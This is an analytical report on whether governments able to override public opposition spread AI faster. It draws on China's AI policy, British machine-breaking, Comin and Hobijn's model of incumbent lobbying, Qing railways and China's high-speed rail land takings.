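# Does state power to override public resistance speed national AI diffusion?

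## The claim and how it can be tested

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into ordinary use. It is separate from inventing a technology or building the best version of it, and plenty of countries have managed one without the other. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), an event transcript, that electricity came out of Britain but the United States applied it faster and more broadly. That history is simplified, since several countries helped develop the generator and the lamp, but scholars also distinguish invention from diffusion. An essay in the China Leadership Monitor uses "innovation capacity" for a state's ability to produce advances new to the world and "diffusion capacity" for its ability to spread them through the economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding told a US Senate committee in *National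 security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) that China was far from a science and technology superpower when measured by diffusion.

Three years later, the worry is often the opposite. Yang and Zhang (2026) warn that the United States could build the most advanced AI models and still lose out to countries that use cheaper ones across their industries. Analysts attribute differences in diffusion to money, skills, wages and other factors. One political explanation is that governments that can override local opposition will put AI into use sooner than governments that must win consent.

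### The case for the claim

Almost any technology worth spreading hurts somebody. It may hurt incumbents (the workers and firms who live from whatever it replaces), the neighbors of a building site, or people who don't want a camera to read their faces. In some countries these people can turn to a veto point, which is a person or body, such as a court or city council, whose refusal can stop a project. Veto points delay even the projects that win in the end, because hearings and lawsuits take time, and investors who expect a long fight may never start. A government with the power to override, meaning the ability to go ahead against organized opposition, avoids most of this. Because AI affects so many trades and places at once, small delays in a country that needs consent could add up to a large gap in adoption.

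Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued something close to this in a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate on China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In Zhang's account, both states want tools for watching their populations, which makes them large and steady customers for facial recognition firms, while the European Union keeps the technology out of public spaces with a few narrow exceptions. Government contracts also give Chinese firms large stores of public and private records to train their systems on, and UAE firms have trained theirs on anonymized hospital data. Both countries have privacy and copyright laws, but the national push for AI often comes first and enforcement is lax. State-owned companies and state investment funds steer money toward chosen projects. Zhang concludes that the UAE's approach "cannot be replicated in a democratic environment."

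Much of this concerns building AI rather than spreading it, and a good part, such as an investment fund backing a start-up, involves no overriding of resistance. Two of Zhang's points do bear on the claim. Because enforcement is lax, a complaint that could tie up a Western firm for years goes nowhere, and the people being filmed had little chance to refuse the cameras.

Hao Chen, a Harvard researcher who studies China's industrial policy, describes a more specific mechanism in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*. The Chinese cities where AI firms cluster depend on migrant workers, most of whom lack local *hukou*, the household registration that entitles a person to public services. Local officials are responsible for registered residents, so migrants who lose their jobs to machines have little influence over the officials who supported the automation. Nicholas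 Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, makes the broader point that Chinese authorities have let personal freedoms grow but have consistently refused to allow independent organizing. Without such organizing, opposition rarely reaches a veto point.

The speed itself is easier to assert than to document. Lorna Enow states the claim most plainly in *The 30-Day problem*, a 2026 post for Oxford's school of government, writing that China's government could decide on a Monday to put a new model into its surveillance systems and have it running nationwide by Friday. The example is hypothetical, and Enow goes on to argue against concluding that democracies should copy China. Huang's comparison is also an illustration. Huang said an American data center takes about three years from breaking ground to a running supercomputer, whereas the Chinese "can build a hospital in a weekend." But Huang attributed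 this to the Chinese being builders, and skill at construction is different from the power to override objectors.

In Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, starts from what Samuel Huntington called the king's dilemma. A ruler who keeps tight control stifles the economy but may lose power by loosening it. In Lind's account, China's leaders dealt with this by keeping political control while allowing private firms, foreign travel for scientists, and some freedom for universities and media under party oversight. Justin Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, sums up the strategy as preserving political dominance while limiting the economic damage of repression.

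Advocates of the claim sometimes cite Lind, who does show that an autocracy can become a technological power. But Lind argues that China succeeded by leaving alone much that it could have crushed. If that is correct, more overriding does not simply produce more technology, and a state that always used its full power would end up with control and stagnation, the first outcome Huntington describes.

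### Law, payment, censorship and force

Governments go ahead against opposition by four main means, and they differ in who can use them and at what cost.

Law is the most common means of overriding resistance. A legislature can shorten a permit process, take land by compulsory purchase, or use preemption, which means that a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject. Payment reduces people's motive for resisting. Chinese officials and lawmakers have discussed many such measures for AI. *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) lists proposals for wage subsidies, retraining and a special insurance fund for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Payment is a borderline case of overriding resistance. People who take the money gladly have consented, but people who take it because the project will go ahead anyway have not, and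 most real compensation falls somewhere in between.

Censorship keeps objectors from finding one another. Lind borrows two terms from the political scientist Margaret Roberts. "Friction" makes unwelcome information slow or tiresome to reach, and "flooding" buries it under other material, so the state seldom needs an outright ban. Lind also describes a shift in China from open violence toward selective, early coercion, some of it carried out by semi-private enforcers whom the party can disown. Bequelin, reviewing Lind's book in *The Perfect Dictatorship?* (2026), doubts that "low-intensity" is the right word, given the crackdown in Xinjiang, and cites Minxin Pei's view that repression now comes before anyone protests.

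The claim is hard to test because a state can prevent opposition from forming. An observer who then sees a technology spread without protest may conclude that people wanted it. The absence of protest is therefore weak evidence either way.

### Regime type and power to override

A test of the claim should compare countries by their governments' power to override a particular opponent on a particular project, not by whether they are democracies or autocracies. Regime type is how a government gets and keeps office, and a democracy can have strong power to override while an autocracy has little.

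Democracies often overrule people too. *How AI Backlash Became Electoral Politics* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) describes how American protests against data centers have set state regulation against federal preemption. If preemption wins, a democracy will have taken the decision away from the people living near the data centers. Democratic governments can also give orders inside their own organizations. In January 2026 the Pentagon required its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release, a directive that Enow discusses at length.

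Autocracies often give way to public resistance. Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, thinks Washington greatly underestimates the obstacles to AI diffusion in China. China's AI Plus plan aims for 70 percent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Yet a court ruled in 2025 that replacing an employee named Liu with an automated system did not give a Beijing company a valid ground for dismissal. The court said the company should first have tried renegotiation, retraining or reassignment, and Beijing's labor bureau published the decision as a model for similar disputes. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hangzhou court likewise said companies may not unilaterally lay off workers or cut their pay because technology has advanced. Scanlon also reports that the authorities froze a driverless taxi company's expansion for several months after taxi drivers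 complained. Citing a single industry representative, Scanlon adds that the delivery platform Meituan has limited its driverless vehicles under pressure to protect human couriers.

Neither court ruling forbids firms to use AI, but both make it more expensive to use AI to cut staff. This slows one kind of diffusion and may not affect others.

According to Chen, local officials in China can ignore displaced workers. Scanlon instead describes local governments as surprisingly responsive, because the party's standing depends on rising living standards and because officials fear collective action. In field experiments that Scanlon cites, Chinese local governments answered 36 percent of citizens' queries, against 22 percent in the United States. But governments can answer queries without making concessions, so these figures do little to settle the disagreement. Both accounts may be right about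 different people. Officials may ignore a scattered workforce without local registration until it becomes large and angry enough to look like a threat to order, as millions of couriers might. If so, the Chinese state's power to override resistance depends on who objects and how visibly, and it will vary by technology.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) make the broadest objection to sorting countries by regime. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, they argue that the effects of AI depend on institutions, civil society and how a country adopts it, and do not divide neatly between democracies and autocracies. Their test case is China, where counts of public dissent have kept rising as digital surveillance deepened, and where protests against pandemic lockdowns spread across the country in 2022 despite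 heavy censorship. Governments of several kinds, including those of Indonesia, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, have taken an interest in the same surveillance tools. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos also doubts that AI can deliver the large-scale, preemptive control that its promoters promise.

This research is about political control, and one could accept all of it and still think that China will install delivery robots faster than Germany. It matters to the claim because it suggests that overriding resistance is risky. If surveillance and censorship leave the grievance in place, a government that pushes a project through may later face unrest or lose public trust, and officials who know this will be selective about which resistance they override. Protesters in China do still face severe consequences, and Carrozza and colleagues grant that surveillance may be suppressing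 some protest.

### What deployment waits for

Testing whether overriding opposition speeds diffusion depends on knowing what was holding the technology up. Deployment requires at least working technology, permission, money and equipment, and willing users. The slowest of these to be met is the binding constraint, which sets the pace of deployment. The power to override opposition mainly affects permission.

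Suppose that the four requirements are worked on in parallel, and that the technology needs 6 years to become good enough, permission 3, money and equipment 5, and users 2. Deployment starts when the last requirement is ready, so it takes 6 years. If a government forces the permit through in 1 year, deployment still takes 6 years because the technology isn't ready any sooner. If the fight over permission would otherwise have lasted 9 years, cutting it to 1 would remove 8 years of dispute but bring deployment forward by only 3, because the technology would still take 6 years.

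| Situation | Technology | Permission | Money and equipment | Users | Years to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short dispute | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Short dispute, overridden | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Long dispute | 6 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Long dispute, overridden | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The time to deployment is *T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃, *t*₄). Overriding public resistance saves time only when permission takes longer than each of the other three requirements, and it can save at most the difference between permission time and the time for the next slowest requirement.

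Real projects are more complicated, in ways that can strengthen or weaken the claim. Sometimes requirements must be met in sequence. If a bank refuses to lend until the permit is in hand, 3 years of permission and 5 of financing take 8 years in total. Cutting permission to 1 year then saves 2 years, even though permission was never the longest item. But overriding resistance can also lengthen another requirement. If people resent a system that the state imposed on them and take 8 years to accept it instead of 2, cutting the 9-year dispute to 1 year allows deployment in year 8, which saves only 1 year. Objectors are also sometimes right, and the time saved by overriding them can later be spent on repairs. Enow cites China's Covid-tracking apps, whose false positives trapped millions of people in lockdown, as the sort of failure that independent scrutiny might have caught.

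Official backing can matter little when the technology isn't ready, as China's humanoid factory robots show. *The AI Race Goes Global*, from the HBS AI Institute, reports that the city of Liuzhou put 200 million yuan into the robot maker UBTECH. The company's plant there reportedly built its first Walker S2 robot in June 2025 and its thousandth that December. But Chen says that such robots have not yet proliferated, largely because their AI models are not good enough. Their hands also lack human dexterity, and models trained on text cope badly with distance, motion and hazard. Chen says clearing these bottlenecks could take five to ten years, if anyone manages it. No opponents are blocking the robots, so the state has no resistance to override. The figure of a thousand robots also measures production rather than diffusion, which begins only when factories keep using them.

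A case counts in favor of the claim only if there was organized opposition, lack of permission was what limited use at the time, and ordinary use spread sooner once the government went ahead despite the opposition. An announcement or official target is not enough. The most informative comparisons are between cases that are as similar as possible, such as the same technology in two cities of one country, or one city before and after a ruling.

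### Rival explanations

Even a case that meets those conditions can mislead, because states with strong power to override public resistance differ from others in many ways that also affect how fast AI spreads. A test must rule out five of these differences as explanations: income, state funding, wages, public enthusiasm and the state's own demand for AI.

Income explains much of the difference in AI use between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts use above half of the working-age population in the UAE and Singapore and under 10 percent in many lower-income economies. Those top two both limit political competition, which fits the claim, but they are also rich, and most of the other high-use economies are in Europe and North America. The estimates come largely from Microsoft Windows users, with adjustments for phones and for computer ownership, so small differences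 between countries mean little.

State funding is harder to separate from the power to override resistance, since the same governments often have both. China runs more than 2,000 government guidance funds, which invest public capital in favored industries, and the HBS AI Institute describes central targets quickly becoming local mandates. Zhang now gives a similar explanation, crediting state-driven overproduction in the Asia Global Institute's *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* (2026) with making electric vehicles, drones and industrial robots so cheap that they spread quickly. Low prices spread such products whether or not anyone has the means to block them. Counting overproduction as evidence for the claim, on the grounds that only a government safe from angry taxpayers could overproduce on such a scale, would stretch the power to override until it covered all of industrial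 policy, and then no case could count against the claim.

Wages matter because an employer buys a machine when it costs less than the labor it saves. High wages speed automation under any government, and China's shrinking working-age population has the same effect. Political power may even slow automation. Bequelin's review suggests that China's authoritarian character mattered most in supplying factories with compliant rural workers and preventing a labor movement. That kept wages low, which weakens the case for buying machines.

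Where the public welcomes AI, the state has no resistance to override. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a cross-country survey, citizens of China and India showed the weakest preference for safety over innovation. Bequelin traces Chinese confidence in progress to four decades of visibly better housing, transport and health care. In contrast, Chris McGuire writes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI is already deeply unpopular in the United States, and he expects it to dominate the 2028 presidential election. Such differences in attitude could make AI spread faster in one country than in another, even if their courts and councils were identical. But these attitudes are not entirely independent of politics. Zhang suggests that the wide use of surveillance tools may have raised trust in the companies that sell them, and people will probably like a product more if censors keep bad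 news about it from them.

The state's own demand for AI is the explanation closest to Zhang's original argument. The Harvard Gazette's *Why China has edge on AI* (2023) reports that dictatorships tend to trail democracies in advanced technologies such as robotics and clean energy, and treats AI in China as a possible exception. A government that wants to watch its population is an unusually good customer for facial recognition software. Its orders would speed up that technology even if nobody objected to it, but they are little evidence about tutoring software or driverless trucks, which the police have no particular reason to buy.

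## Luddites in Britain, railways in Qing China and telephones in Japan

Britain is the best historical case for the claim that state power to override public resistance speeds diffusion. In the early nineteenth century, its government sent soldiers against workers who broke textile machines and hanged some of them. The country then mechanized ahead of the rest of Europe.

The Luddite protests began in February 1811 in Arnold, a village near Nottingham. Knitters there took wires out of the stocking frames (knitting machines) of employers who underpaid them or hired people without an apprenticeship, and left the wires in local churches. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the knitters planned to return the wires once the employers changed these practices. The employers refused, and on the night of 11 March the knitters smashed about 60 frames. Over the next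 year the attacks spread to the cotton mills of Lancashire and to Yorkshire, where men who trimmed woollen cloth by hand destroyed the frames that did the same job. The machine-breakers claimed to follow a mythical Ned Ludd, so people called them Luddites.

Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in February 1812. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than Wellington had at the start of the Peninsular Campaign against Napoleon in 1808, and the courts hanged more than thirty Luddites in 1812 and 1813. Horn (2005) gives these figures in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* and adds that the Luddites and the rural rioters of 1830 together killed two people. The government also paid spies and built 155 barracks in industrial districts between 1792 and 1815. Between 1793 and 1820 Parliament passed more than 60 acts against collective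 action by workers. It also repealed the old apprenticeship laws that workers wanted enforced, and a petition with a reported 130,000 signatures brought them no real help.

Britain had an elected Parliament and working courts throughout, but few workers could vote. After Parliament turned them down, they had no formal way left to block the change, and in that sense the British state had great power to override them.

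### What the repression achieved

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks the state's power to override resistance mattered a great deal. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), he argues that societies can become trapped when the people who lose out to labor-replacing machines keep blocking them. He argues that Britain escaped because its government sided with merchants and mill-owners, whose factories it considered critical to the country's position in trade.

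The historian Horn offers a more specific mechanism, that repression gave investors confidence. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny, which spins several threads at once. A mob destroyed the first one in 1767, and two years later a crowd took more apart. Hargreaves then moved to Nottinghamshire, a county notorious for attacks on machinery, and started again. Horn believes a manufacturer on the Continent would have found this incomprehensible. In the French town of Saint-Étienne in the 1780s, metalworkers drove out two craftsmen from Liège who had brought a faster way to forge musket barrels, and the town government sided with the workers. In 1789, French workers broke machines during a revolution. Manufacturers came to fear what Horn calls "the threat from below", and many avoided new machinery. British manufacturers had no such fear, since they could count on the state to put down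 riots and few expected a revolution. Horn calls this interpretation provisional.

The French monarchy was absolute, so on paper it had more authority than Britain's government, and by Horn's own account its support helped mechanization accelerate in the years just before 1789. In the Revolution, the French state lost the ability to suppress unrest without being overthrown. But according to a 2012 review, Horn's later book, *The Path Not Taken* (2006), argues that state intervention took France along a different route to industry, one that historians have underestimated, and that the Revolution was good for French economic development overall.

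It is harder to show that troops sped up mechanization in Britain, because the historians David Landes and Joel Mokyr doubt that machine-breaking was a serious obstacle to it. The Midlands Luddites destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 stocking frames, and many of them didn't object to machinery itself. In November 1811 a group broke into a house at Bulwell and destroyed all the new wide frames, which let employers use cheaper labor, but left the standard ones alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called such machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot." Sending soldiers into a wage dispute may help employers without making a technology spread faster.

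Machine-breakers delayed some machines in some places, and Horn lists examples. In the West Country, the gig mill, which raised the nap on woollen cloth, disappeared after the violence of 1799–1802 and returned only after 1815. An attack in Leicester in 1787 seems to have delayed mechanized spinning there for a generation. But the West Country was already losing its trade to Yorkshire, so the country as a whole probably lost little from the delay. If a technology can move to another region, the government doesn't have to overcome resistance everywhere for the country to adopt it.

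The best measurements come from the later Swing riots. Between 1830 and 1832, farm laborers in southern and eastern England burned barns and smashed threshing machines in more than 3,000 incidents. Threshing grain by hand had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income, and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 60 regional newspapers and a set of farming surveys for mentions of the machines and matched them to riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

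Threshing machines and riots could both have resulted from something else, such as large farms with many poor workers. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had less use for machines for reasons unrelated to how angry their laborers were. These parishes had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830, although they had been no calmer before. Machines increased rioting only about a third as much near manufacturing towns, where displaced threshers could find other work.

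The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but overriding the resistance does not seem to have made threshing machines spread quickly. In a policy brief on the same research, Caprettini and Voth (2018) reported that farmers in the riot areas avoided installing new machines of any kind. They also found that after 1830 patenting was lower the closer a parish lay to the violence, a pattern absent from earlier data. In their working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, they said the slowdown lasted for decades. This result is missing from their 2020 article, so it deserves less weight than the link between machines and riots. But Horn, using other sources, similarly concludes that threshing machines did not return in anything like the same numbers to most of southern England for at least a generation.

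These farmers had the law, the courts and the army behind them, but laborers living nearby could still easily burn their barns. In the previous section's terms, the government had settled the question of permission, and the binding constraint had moved to the users.

### When the opponents own the old technology

Threshers and knitters had little to offer a government, but owners of canals, telegraph companies and shipyards have money and can ask the state to use its power against a new technology. Joel Mokyr and others had collected anecdotes of this, but in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2006) tried to measure it. Their working paper, whose 2009 published version reaches the same conclusion, covers 20 technologies, from steamships and Bessemer steel to mobile phones, in 23 countries between 1788 and 2001.

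A simple comparison of countries would prove little, since a rich country with good courts may adopt every technology sooner for many reasons. Comin and Hobijn therefore split the technologies into two groups. Those in the first group had a close predecessor, an older technology that did nearly the same job almost as well. They estimate, for example, that the telephone made a typical communication task about three times faster than the telegraph did. Technologies in the second group were so superior that no rival could block them. The Bessemer converter made five tons of steel in half an hour, whereas the older crucible method took two weeks to make 50 pounds. General advantages such as wealth and good government should help both groups equally. If a political institution matters more for technologies with a close predecessor, the likely reason is that owners of the older technology lobbied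 for protection.

Simplified, their equation is

*y* = controls + β₂*R* + β₃(*I* × *R*)

where *y* is how widely a country uses a technology in a given five-year period, *R* is a score for one of its institutions, and *I* is 1 if the technology has a close predecessor and 0 if it does not. The controls include income, schooling, electricity production and the usual spread of each technology over time. β₂ is the effect of the institution on technologies without a close predecessor. β₃ is the extra effect on those with one, and it is Comin and Hobijn's measure of lobbying.

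All four institutions that Comin and Hobijn tested were related to diffusion in the way they predicted. Where a technology had a close predecessor, more democracy and more effective courts were associated with relatively faster diffusion, while military rule and an independent legislature were associated with slower diffusion. An independent legislature presumably slows diffusion because legislators who answer to nobody can sell their votes. Comin and Hobijn estimate that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation between countries in how far such technologies spread.

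The democracy result is weaker evidence against the claim than it appears. One extra point on a ten-point democracy scale went with a fall of 0.11 in *y* for technologies without a close predecessor. For technologies with one, the effect was 0.13 higher, for a total of +0.02. On these numbers, democracy roughly cancels out the advantage that owners of old technology would otherwise have, and democracies did not adopt every kind of new technology faster.

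The result for legislatures gives the claim some support. Comin and Hobijn scored countries from 0, for no legislature, to 3, for a legislature that can override the executive's vetoes. A legislature with a high score is close to what this report calls a veto point, and high scores went with slower diffusion where incumbents stood to lose from the new technology.

### Two governments that sided with the incumbents

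Comin and Hobijn illustrate the argument with railways in Qing China in the second half of the nineteenth century. Boats already carried coal and grain on China's rivers and canals, and a railway was perhaps two or three times better for freight. Boat owners stood to lose from railways, and so did officials who profited from shipping the rice tribute, a tax in grain, by canal. Opponents blew up bridges. Officials refused permits or kept lines off good terrain, and insisted on Chinese-made parts. By the end of the century China had 829 kilometers of railway, while Spain, with about a nineteenth of the land, had 13 times that length.

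Spain and Portugal had governments about as autocratic as China's for much of this period, but in Comin and Hobijn's account they had no navigable rivers and so no canal lobby. The Spanish state gave railway builders duty-free imports, land on favorable terms and tax breaks. In Japan, which they put in the same group, the government guaranteed some companies an 8 percent return and had built over 60 percent of the network itself by 1885. Belgium, which had canals and a relatively democratic government, also built quickly. Of these countries, only China had both a canal lobby and a government open to its influence.

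The comparison simplifies the history. Boats carried port wine down the Douro in Portugal, so "no navigable rivers" is too strong. By Comin and Hobijn's own scores, Japan had become much less autocratic than China before building any railways. China was also poorer than the countries it is compared with, and many of its officials distrusted railways because foreigners were proposing them. Still, China's autocratic government had ample power to push railways through and used it to keep them out.

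Their other case is Japan from 1932 to 1945, when the military controlled the government. Japanese telephone makers had begun by assembling imported parts, and some merged with foreign subsidiaries to get better technology. Once they had nearly caught up, they lobbied for limits on foreign ownership and a ban on foreign investment. The military government granted both, and improvement in telephones stalled. The telegraph, which Japanese firms had already mastered, was unaffected. In France telegrams per person peaked around 1920 and then fell as people switched to telephones, but in Japan they did not fall during the 1930s. Japan had caught up with France in telephones per person just before the military took over. The gap then reopened and did not close until 1960.

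The same government protected older cotton mills by restricting output more tightly on spindles installed after 1932 than on older ones. Some cement companies with modern machinery left the industry's cartel in order to expand, and in December 1934 the government agreed to force them to accept the cartel's limits. Here the state overrode organized opposition from the firms with the better machines.

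War could instead explain why telephones stayed out of Japanese homes, since Japan was fighting in China from 1937 and shortages alone would have had that effect. The cotton and cement rules came earlier, so they are better evidence.

### The price of protection

Comin and Hobijn's three-period model shows when an incumbent can afford to buy this kind of help. In period 1 only the old technology exists, and its maker can offer the ruler money to regulate the new one. The new technology arrives in period 2. By period 3 its maker has learned to produce it so cheaply that it outcompetes the old one even when regulated, so lobbying can only delay it.

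The model uses these quantities:

- *d* is the productivity of the new technology relative to the old one.
- *a* is the initial cost of making a machine of either kind, here 1.
- *τ* is the cost that regulation adds to each new machine, also 1.
- *α* governs how quickly extra machines stop being useful, since *x* old machines produce *x* to the power *α*. Here it is 0.5.
- *b* is the value to the ruler of one period in power.
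- *β* is, roughly, the ruler's chance of staying in power after imposing the regulation.
- *S* is the cost of getting the regulation past courts and other bodies.

Regulation fails to stop the new technology in period 2 if *d* × (*a*/(*a* + *τ*))^*α* is at least 1, where *d* is the new technology's productivity relative to the old one's. With these numbers, *a*/(*a* + *τ*) is ½ and its square root is 0.71, so a technology at least 1.41 (1/0.71) times as productive as the old one spreads at once under any regime.

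Now suppose *d* is 1.2. With regulation in place, the old maker can keep its customers by charging up to *p* = (*a* + *τ*) × *d*^(−1/*α*), which is 2/1.44, or 1.39. Its profit in period 2 is

Π = (*p* − *a*) × (*α*/*p*)^(1/(1−*α*)) = 0.39 × 0.36² ≈ 0.05.

The old maker would never pay more than this for protection, because the new technology takes over in period 3 anyway, as long as a new machine costs less than 0.44 by then.

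The ruler's price is 2*b*(1 − *β*) + *S*, the expected loss from being thrown out for the last two periods plus the cost of forcing the rule through. A ruler who risks nothing is certain to stay in power (*β* = 1), so if *S* is 0.01, the price is 0.01. The incumbent can pay that, and the new technology is delayed. For a ruler who must face voters, suppose *b* is 1 and regulating cuts the chance of staying in power to 0.9. The price is then at least 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2, four times what the incumbent can pay.

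| Productivity of new technology (*d*) | Most the incumbent can pay | Secure ruler (price 0.01) | Ruler facing re-election (price 0.2 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.06 | Delayed | Spreads at once |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | Delayed | Spreads at once |
| 1.4 | 0.005 | Spreads at once | Spreads at once |
| 1.5 | Regulation cannot stop it | Spreads at once | Spreads at once |

At 1.4 the regulation would still work, but the incumbent would have to cut its price almost to cost to keep its customers, leaving too little profit to pay even a ruler who asks for little. Incumbents can delay modest improvements much more easily than large ones.

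The ruler in this model cares only about money and staying in office. Many real governments want a technology for its own sake, and the claim about state power mostly concerns them. If the secure ruler values having the new technology one period sooner at 0.1, the price of protection rises from 0.01 to 0.11, and the incumbent's 0.05 is no longer enough to buy it. The effect of the power to override on diffusion then depends on how much the ruler wants the technology compared with what the technology's opponents can offer.

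### How far the result reaches

In Comin and Hobijn's model, the incumbents are concentrated producers who can spend their profits on lobbying. Those profits shrink toward zero as the old industry becomes more competitive, so a trade made up of many small producers cannot buy protection. Workers don't appear as a lobby. Comin and Hobijn class industrial robots as having no competing predecessor, even though they say robots replaced manual labor. Their result therefore has almost no bearing on the Luddites, or on dispersed drivers and couriers today. It applies more naturally to Chinese taxi companies with ties to city governments, because they profit from the old technology and have access to the officials who could protect them.

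The sample also limits the result, since all 23 countries are industrial economies and China is not among them. Military regimes make up about 2 percent of the records. Comin and Hobijn measured the quality of courts once, in the early 1980s, and applied that score to the whole period. When they looked only at changes within each country over time, the effect of democracy fell by about half and lost statistical significance, while the effect of independent legislatures remained. The democracy result therefore comes largely from differences between countries, which leaves more room for other explanations.

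### Rulers with something of their own to lose

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in a 2000 paper that rulers have little reason to stop a new technology that only reduces their income, since they can tax the people who gain. They will block it if it threatens their hold on power, because they can't collect the tax once overthrown. In a follow-up two years later, Acemoglu and Robinson concluded that rulers seldom block development when political competition is strong or when their own position is very secure. Blocking is more likely in between, when a ruler faces little open competition but could still lose power. They also found that an outside threat makes blocking less likely, since a backward country may lose to its enemies.

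Frieden and Silve (2022), in *The political reception of innovations*, ask which technologies an elite will favor. Their elite controls policy and can take over a new technology, tax it, encourage it or block it. Its income is roughly

*U* = *rK* + *φT*

where *K* is the wealth that the elite already owns, *r* is the return on it, *T* is the tax raised from the new technology, and *φ* is the share of that tax that reaches the elite. Suppose the elite owns 100 and a new technology would cut its return from 5 percent to 4, a loss of 1, while yielding 3 in tax. An elite that keeps half of the tax gains 1.5 and lets the technology in. An elite that keeps a fifth gains only 0.6 and is better off blocking it.

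In their model the outcome also depends on whether people can hide the technology or move it abroad. A railway is hard to hide and impossible to move, so a government that dislikes one can stop it. A foreign merchant built a demonstration line in Beijing in 1865, and the Qing government had it torn up. In 1876 foreign merchants opened a ten-mile line near Shanghai, and within a year the viceroy ordered its removal. Frieden and Silve attribute this resistance to the elite, whose income was threatened by the foreign goods that railways would bring in, whereas Comin and Hobijn emphasize the canal interests. In Argentina the landowners needed railways to get wheat and beef to the ports, so the government encouraged railway building. By 1914 the Argentine network was about as extensive as Britain's.

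The later history of China's railways fits Acemoglu and Robinson's point about outside threats. After Japan defeated China in 1895, the Qing court turned to building railways, and the country had roughly 9,000 kilometers of track by 1911. That year the government took over lines that provincial investors had been financing and pledged them to foreign banks. Protests broke out, most seriously in Sichuan, and the court sent troops there from neighboring Hubei. Soldiers who remained in Hubei mutinied in October, and the dynasty fell within months.

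## High-speed rail in China, and the plants that protesters stopped

A century after a dispute over railways helped bring down the Qing dynasty, China's Communist government built the longest high-speed rail network in the world. The first line designed entirely for high speed opened between Beijing and Tianjin in August 2008. By the end of 2025 China had more than 50,000 kilometers, according to Xinhua's *China's railway network handles record 4.13 billion passenger trips* (2026), an average of nearly 3,000 kilometers a year since that opening. Global Times' *China to advance 400-km/h rail technology* (2026) reports that planners want about 60,000 kilometers open by 2030 and 70,000 by 2035.

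The Chinese government took land for its high-speed rail network from farmers who had little chance to refuse, and people who believe that power to override resistance speeds diffusion often cite the network. But the government also had cheap credit and provinces that competed for stations, and it has repeatedly abandoned chemical and nuclear plants after a few days of street protest.

### How China built the network

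Lawrence, Bullock and Liu (2019) describe the process in detail in *China's High-Speed Rail Development*. They wrote for the World Bank, which helped finance some 2,600 kilometers of the lines, so they knew the projects well but were not neutral about them.

In 2004 the State Council, China's cabinet, approved a plan for 12,000 kilometers of high-speed rail by 2020. The existing railways were close to full, and moving passengers onto new tracks would make room for freight. During the 2008 financial crisis the government raised the target to 16,000 kilometers to stimulate the economy. In 2016 it set a target of 45,000 kilometers by 2030, which China reached around the end of 2023. Lawrence and colleagues think that such unwavering support from the top may be unique to China's political system and hard to copy.

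The railway also needed land. In China the state owns urban land and village collectives own most rural land, which families farm under long contracts. Under the *China Land management law* (2004), the version in force while much of the network was built, the state could take land in the public interest if it paid compensation. The payment was based on farm output, and compensation for the land and the resettlement subsidy together could not exceed 30 times the land's average annual output. If a field yielded crops worth 1,500 yuan a year, its farmers could get at most 45,000 yuan, even if a new station was about to make the land worth many times more.

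Lawmakers later removed the ceiling, as Lou Jianbo, a law professor at Peking University, said in CGTN's *China's new Land Administrative Law protects farmer rights, increase land-use efficiency* (2020). The National People's Congress' amended *Land Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019) requires local officials to publish the plan for at least 30 days, assess the risk to social stability and listen to the villagers. They must hold a hearing if most members of the collective think the compensation breaks the law, and they may not leave farmers with a lower standard of living. If some households still refuse to sign, officials record the refusal in their application and proceed. Only higher levels of government can veto a taking. The State Council, for example, must approve any taking of protected prime farmland.

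These rules describe how officials should behave, but *China targets land grabs, forced evictions in new law* (Inquirer, 2020) reports that over three decades authorities took millions of hectares of land from farmers and gave it to developers, often paying the farmers little or nothing. Most of that land went to expanding cities, not to railways.

The 857-kilometer line from Guiyang to Guangzhou, through the mountains of southern China, permanently took land from 64,030 people and displaced about 8,000, or roughly nine for each kilometer. Officials consulted villages from early 2008 about the route, the stations and the rates of compensation, according to the World Bank (2017). Trains began running in December 2014, ahead of schedule, and the line cost 9 percent more than planned because the railway ministry had decided to build it for higher speeds. Three provinces were supposed to finish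 extra income programs for the affected farmers, about 3 percent of the total support, by 2014. The money for these programs arrived only after September 2016, and one province expected to finish in March 2018. The World Bank lent part of the money for the line and applied its own resettlement rules, so farmers along other lines may have fared worse.

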